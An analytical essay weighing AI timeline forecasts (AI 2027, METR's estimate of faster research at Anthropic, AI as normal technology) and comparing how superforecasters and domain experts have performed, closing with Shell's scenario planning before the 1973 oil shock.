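Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their median forecasts several times and changed which milestones they were forecasting. A leading company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder standard, met roughly when the company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones.

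| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

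In 2025 the dates moved later because of events and changes to the forecasting model. In April 2026 they moved earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues also report that one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. An honest forecaster should expect to revise in both directions, because if she could tell in advance which way she would move, she should have moved already. But each dated forecast needs its own score, or the latest revision will hide the earlier errors.

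*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, and that the extra productivity (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. He thought automation would correspond to a multiple of 20. The extra productivity would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automation in May 2028. If he had started from the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in a survey, the same calculation would have given September 2027.

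The full model could now estimate the requirements for an automated coder from task length, programmers' productivity or AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts, because all three methods feed into the same model of how computing and research produce better AI. An error in that model would affect every date. Less than three months later, there was a result that had been very unlikely under the model.

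### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

That result came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance probably explained about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

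Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

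Lifland and colleagues had written the 4% down, so anyone can see how large the surprise was. But METR's estimate of 1.7 is weaker evidence than a true speed-up of 1.7 would be, because the estimate could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting something like this if the speed-up was real and a 15% chance if it was much smaller. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 4% probability only to about 14%. So anyone who now believes the estimate must also have lost some trust in the model that made it so improbable. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model, but they also kept using it. They selected the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR's figure cannot also confirm the February date, because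 they used it to produce that date.

A second question is whether AI caused the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each had contributed half and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of 12.

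Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those reports. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3. He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive would probably give them more computing for experiments.

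The two surveys covered different companies, and OpenAI's compared the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.3 is too large for staff reports to be a precise indicator. They are consistent with METR's finding that AI helps, but they give little idea of how much.

Some people had expected the news. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had said much the same for months. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. Anyone who believed that figure had already counted part of the evidence and should have changed their forecast less in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

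### AI as a normal technology

The best-known rival to *AI 2027* appeared in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI from its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, and many limits on the system lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

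Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "very weak claim" that many readers will find almost tautological. That makes it hard to test. They warned readers not to adopt their view merely because GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, had disappointed people, since the view does not depend on how capable each new model is. Test scores therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1 for the core of their thesis. However, they have said that the normal technology view will have been wrong or will no longer be useful if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can do.

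Narayanan and Kapoor also think that social effects are harder to predict than technical ones. Their example is a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for the years to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he later conceded. If that pattern holds, accurate technical predictions for 2025 and 2026 are a poor reason to trust the political and economic parts of *AI 2027*.

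The two teams met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, sets out what they agreed on. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029.

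The agreement about 2029 lasted a year. Since the November 2026 update, Kokotajlo and Lifland have considered it quite possible that such AI will arrive before 2028, so the two scenarios now make different predictions about the near future.

### Observations that would separate them

The two views differ most clearly on what will happen as AI takes over nearly all the tasks in AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically. Narayanan expects no sudden change, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but engineers have not become obsolete. A forecaster could write down now, for each view, the probability that the pace of progress will double again within a year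 of AI handling, say, 95% of research tasks. If those probabilities were 60% for *AI 2027* and 10% for Narayanan's view, seeing that doubling would multiply the odds in favor of *AI 2027* by six.

METR's estimate of a doubling is partial evidence on this point. The joint essay predicted that automating parts of AI research would accelerate progress, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. The estimate fits that prediction badly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow progress later. He therefore updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards the explosion of progress that might follow. The same evidence can have a different likelihood ratio for each of these hypotheses.

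The scenarios also differ on whether AI that excels at AI research would quickly come to excel at other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need years of real-world feedback. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives no reason to change one's mind about how quickly the ability would spread. A better indicator would be how soon a system that excels at AI research can also do other work, such as managing a hospital, without first being used in hospitals.

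The gap between tests and ordinary work already provides some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of task length with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* curve predicts tasks more than 100 times as long as those AI completed at either company. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found task length roughly on the predicted pace or at two-thirds of it, but they used METR's well-defined tasks. Which result matters more depends on whether AI research is closer to a test or to messy office work. METR's estimate suggests that progress can speed up a good deal despite the gap.

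All of these indicators could come too late. Someone choosing a degree this year, or a government drafting a law, may need an answer before AI has automated its own research. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, so most of the time to act would be gone before the scenarios visibly differed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends his framework "unless and until" there is a break such as AI improving itself without people. He also considers such self-improvement an important target for regulation, because people could lose control there. Lifland and colleagues want to pause or slow development before anyone reaches that point. Both sides therefore want governments or companies to restrain the development that would best test their views.

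## Weighing superforecasters against AI experts

Someone who has to make a decision about AI before the scenarios visibly differ can still consult superforecasters and AI experts. Superforecasters have shown they can predict events, though mostly political ones less than a year away. AI experts understand the technology, but few have any forecasting record. The choice between them matters, because in 2022 the typical AI expert thought human extinction from AI was eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

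### The 2022 tournament

Those estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran it over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts in roughly equal numbers, and the 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first forecast alone, then with a team from their own group, then in a mixed team, and finally after reading how another team had reasoned. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute's staff, says the organisers wanted to reward both accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

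The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, and they could never pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. For the distant questions, they therefore rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In trials on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Extra effort may not make forecasts of extinction much more accurate, and anyone who enters a second tournament can base their guesses on the published results of the first.

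The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave practically zero.

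Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found hardly any quantitative models. One explanation was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that AI might look for resources in space, which would make it less dangerous to people on Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these hunches as no more credible than anyone else's. That seems fair, but it applies to the low estimates as much as the high ones.

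### Why the two sides did not converge

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk worked with 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These experts were much more worried than the AI experts in the tournament.

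Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, a slightly broader outcome than extinction, by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against lack of effort and misunderstanding as reasons why the gap persisted. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's summary left out its opening point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed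 for survival gives a high risk of catastrophe, whereas starting from the steps needed for a catastrophe gives a low one.

Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair.

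Some of this comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 20%. METR then finds the dangerous abilities, and the sceptic moves to 0.8% and the expert to 22%. The sceptic's estimate is now eight times as high, but the gap has grown from 19.9 to 21.2 points. The ratio between the two estimates has fallen from 200 to about 28. The 5% figure mostly reflects changes in the higher estimate, so it is a poor guide to how much the sceptics would learn.

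The groups also expected to learn from different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from many of the commonly debated ability tests.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They differed about speed, with the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the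 main force in world events at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to more basic beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the large animals that died out after humans arrived, so the dispute was partly about reference classes. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. One reader replied that people who predict a break with the past have to argue in steps because they can't point to a record. Another answered, correctly, that this explains why their arguments are long but doesn't make long arguments any more reliable.

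One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people's estimates depend that much on their peers' estimates, the agreement of 11 concerned experts is much weaker evidence than 11 independent opinions would be.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

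| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results largely reflect the same cause, that language models improved faster than people expected. The appropriate likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat each group as a single forecaster and the results as independent.

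Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. We can't tell from so few questions whether the AI experts understood their subject better or were merely more optimistic about it.

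Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

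Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk, so it didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Luck makes up a good part of anyone's score on so few questions, so a weak correlation could have gone undetected, though a strong one probably would have appeared.

Older forecasts give some evidence about longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over decades, but a forecaster has to check whether it does for each subject.

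The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project, a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its methods and first results. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts and superforecasters seldom differed much in the first three surveys.

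The experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together. In the first wave, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. They answered again nine months later, in the eighth wave, in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The other medians below come from the eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and from the ninth, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

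| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AGI arrives, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

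AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. In the first three rows of the table, the superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts, although they expected slower progress in the tournament.

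Both groups could still be wrong. While the eighth wave was open, METR reported that a new Anthropic model could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes, nearly as long as either group expected by the end of the year. The convergence also doesn't settle the dispute about extinction, because the ninth wave covered a different outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of AI causing such a catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

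In the tenth and latest published wave, from June and July 2026, panellists forecast the effects of slow and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in this scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Even 10% is far below the explosive growth that Davidson found in many standard models once AI replaces workers. The experts evidently expect something to prevent such growth, or have kept their forecasts fairly close to the existing trend.

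One of the panel's best-known results turned out to mean something different from what people thought. The report on the first waves said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In fact the organisers had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. titotal explains why the two answers can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert believes rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The panel scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share:

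0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

If the panel used absolute error instead, her best answer would be the median, 10%, which also differs from the 20% she believes. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and there is no way to know how many others did.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct forecast would be hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also pointed out that none of the report's main findings depended on this result. titotal suggested asking for both the direct belief and a prediction of the vote, which would have solved the problem. Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the error, also objected that the slowest scenario already included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The list had no catch-all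 option, so anyone who expected less progress than that had nowhere to put their probability.

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

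Todd's comparison agrees with the tournament's results on AI, but it covers one short period in which progress sped up. Anyone who was consistently optimistic about AI would have looked accurate, whatever their reasons. Like Todd, most panellists were right that AI would not yet have large effects on the economy.

### AI and the Millennium Prize

The panel also forecast an event in mathematics that had no base rate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts, made in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in solving one. "Substantially" meant that five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters'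 median for 2030 was almost the same.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2%, 40% and 80%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that he first looked at how often anyone solves such problems. People had solved one of the seven, and he put the problems' average age at about 100 years. He did not turn this into a rate, but it works out to one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of a solution is just under 1% a year, or about 4% by the end of 2030, before considering whether AI would be involved.

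Mayland's 40% came mostly from a single remark. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland considered whether this was hype or a serious estimate from someone who could see the work, and gave it a good deal of weight. He thought he could have believed too much hype, or that problems very hard for people could prove easier for machines, but that he was more likely to be underestimating progress. He suspected that other panellists had lower numbers because they had not seen the remark or were concentrating on the prize rules.

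Those rules explain his 2% for 2027. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only when it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. For the one earlier success, the Poincaré conjecture, recognition took seven years. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast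 "pure fantasy".

Because of the two-year rule, the question for 2027 should still resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% will then score better than the experts' 10%, even though OpenAI published the solution more than a year before the deadline. His low number correctly reflected the prize rules and had little to do with AI. The 2030 question is a better test of his views on AI, and his 40% there was twice the typical answer. Hassabis's estimate pointed to mid-2026, which was only a couple of months early, although the solution came from a different company. One example is weak evidence for trusting such remarks in general, but a forecaster who had stayed with the historical rate would have been much more surprised.

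### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a superforecaster's long record on ordinary questions can hide enormous errors about rare events such as extinction. They calculate that detecting such errors could take a hundred million forecasts. Their example compares F, an all-knowing forecaster, with G, who never gives a probability below 1%. This limit affects only the 1% of events that are less likely than that, and it lowers G's score only slightly even there. Under the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per question.

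Luck has a much larger effect. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the typical error in the average is:

√(0.1 / N)

After 10,000 forecasts this is about 0.003, or 30 times the advantage they are trying to detect. After 100 million it is about 0.00003, small enough that F would reliably be ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this kind of overestimate in practice.

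That conclusion holds for overall scores, where a few rare events have little effect among many ordinary ones. A test that uses only rare events needs far fewer forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent risks a 1% chance, and a rival gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If the first forecaster is right, about three of the risks should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none does. If none happens, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour is about 20. Separating the tournament's 3% from its 0.38% would be easier still, since 100 independent risks with no disasters would favour the lower number by about 14 to 1.

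To test whether a person exaggerates rare dangers in general, a researcher could plausibly collect hundreds of coups, epidemics or bank failures that the person had called unlikely. The results would be much weaker evidence about the person's AI forecasts, because someone might be well calibrated on coups and badly wrong about machines. For example, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts that matched the observed frequencies in general but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

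Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. Because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates heavily, they think an unsure forecaster will report the upper end of her range. This distorts the estimate less than it seems to, since the best estimate for someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% is already about 5%. Their concern about selection is harder to answer. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to become forecasters.

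Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose, because earlier research had found that trained generalists were more accurate than domain experts. They wrote this before the institute graded the tournament. On AI progress, at least, the evidence since then favours the experts.

AI systems now make forecasts, and on ordinary questions the best of them are about as accurate as the best people. In July 2026 the institute announced that several had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the market prices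 it was shown. Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and machines answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that its professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points. Nobody knows how much accuracy these systems lose on less conventional questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers this the main thing to find out. When he asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, they gave 1% and 2.2%, and he concluded that the question was probably too unusual for them.

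### Choosing weights for each kind of question

For politics, law or prices over the next year or so, a forecaster should normally start with the median forecast of several superforecasters. If she can't afford them, an AI forecaster is a reasonable substitute. Domain experts can still supply facts that outsiders might miss, as Hassabis's remark did for Mayland.

For AI test scores over the next few years, she should start from the recent trend and give experts more weight than superforecasters. If she trusts the groups equally at first and treats the tournament's AI results as a likelihood ratio of 4 in the experts' favor, the experts get 80% of the weight. To use invented numbers, if experts give a milestone a 50% chance and superforecasters give it 20%, her forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%. She might go somewhat higher, because both groups have predicted slower progress than actually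 occurred. She should also consider company leaders' predictions that give specific dates, but add extra time to them. However, leaders have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and Todd's range of six to 18 months comes from an unusually fast period.

The superforecasters' caution has more support on questions about how quickly people will build and use a technology. They were closer on hydrogen and carbon capture, though still too optimistic. Mayland was similarly cautious about self-driving taxis. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%, because he thought regulation and city-by-city expansion would hold them back. His caution was specific to deployment, since he had been more optimistic than the typical expert about AI's chances on the Millennium Prize.

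Neither group has a track record that favours it on extinction this century. Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both might be wrong, and he treats their numbers as a starting point for discussion. Weighting the two medians equally gives 1.7%. Giving one group 80% of the weight changes this only to 0.9% or 2.5%, depending on the group, which is a much narrower range than the spread of forecasts within each group.

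She can do a little better by separating when powerful AI will arrive from what it will do. The panel's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If she leaves out the middle scenario and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the total risk is 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 50% because of the experts' better record on AI, the total becomes 6%. Even a large change in her view of AI progress less than doubles the risk. The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 nearly agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

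## Acting when no single probability can be defended

The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 both explained their numbers, but neither had a track record that settled who was right. A minister who consults them still has to decide what to do. She can plan for several futures without saying how likely each one is, or she can give each a range of probabilities instead of a single number. People have tried both, mostly in the oil business and in climate policy, where the same difficulty came up decades ago.

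### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning means writing a few detailed accounts of how the future might go and checking plans against each of them. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who ran Royal Dutch/Shell's planning team through the 1970s, describes how the oil company came to use it. Wack argued that managers come to rely on ordinary forecasts because they are often right, but that these forecasts then miss the large shifts for which a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

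Shell's early scenarios were not much use. In 1970, planners at its French company built four scenarios from two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market. The scenarios led only to a set of simple, conflicting strategies. Another four scenarios, for the whole company, gave top managers nothing they could act on. These managers were used to uncertainty and regularly risked $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but there they had geological theory and similar rock formations to guide them.

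Wack looked for consequences that were already on their way. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares less than a week later. He called these consequences "predetermined elements", and his team found one by asking what each oil-producing country would want to do. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped as much as its customers wanted, it could not usefully spend the income. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than output. No country had both plenty of oil and a good reason to pump it quickly. Meanwhile, Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. The planners concluded that producers would hold oil back and that prices would rise steeply.

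Most of Shell's managers expected to go on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. In September 1972 the planners showed them what that would require. One scenario required three miracles. Explorers would have to find enough new oil in every region at once. Producing countries would have to sell as much as anyone wanted and let inflation erode the proceeds. Supply would also have to escape any interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss. Shell's exploration staff gave the necessary discoveries a 30% chance in each region. If there were three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be 0.3³, or about 3%.

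The scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but the disruption came in autumn 1973 with the oil embargo.

Wack's account of scenario planning at Shell doesn't really fit the usual description of it as a method without probabilities. By 1973 his team had dropped the rival scenarios as implausible and treated a steep rise in the oil price as certain, with only its date and size open. The scenarios helped managers believe this forecast.

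### What a scenario exercise involves, and whether it works

In a typical exercise now, the planners choose two uncertainties that matter a great deal to the decision and that many other things depend on, such as the strength of a country's economy and of its political leadership. They combine a high and a low value of each to get four combinations, then write a story for each one, often by assuming the end state and asking what could have led to it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, describes how the writers then go back and forth between the story and the available data and models to check that they agree. Finally, the organisation looks for the stories in which its current plan would fail.

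There is little evidence that these methods improve decisions. Shell is the standard success story, but Wack was describing his own work, and nobody knows how the company would have done without the scenarios. Wack judged scenarios by whether managers acted differently, and by that test the 1972 scenarios mostly failed, since no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them in the following months.

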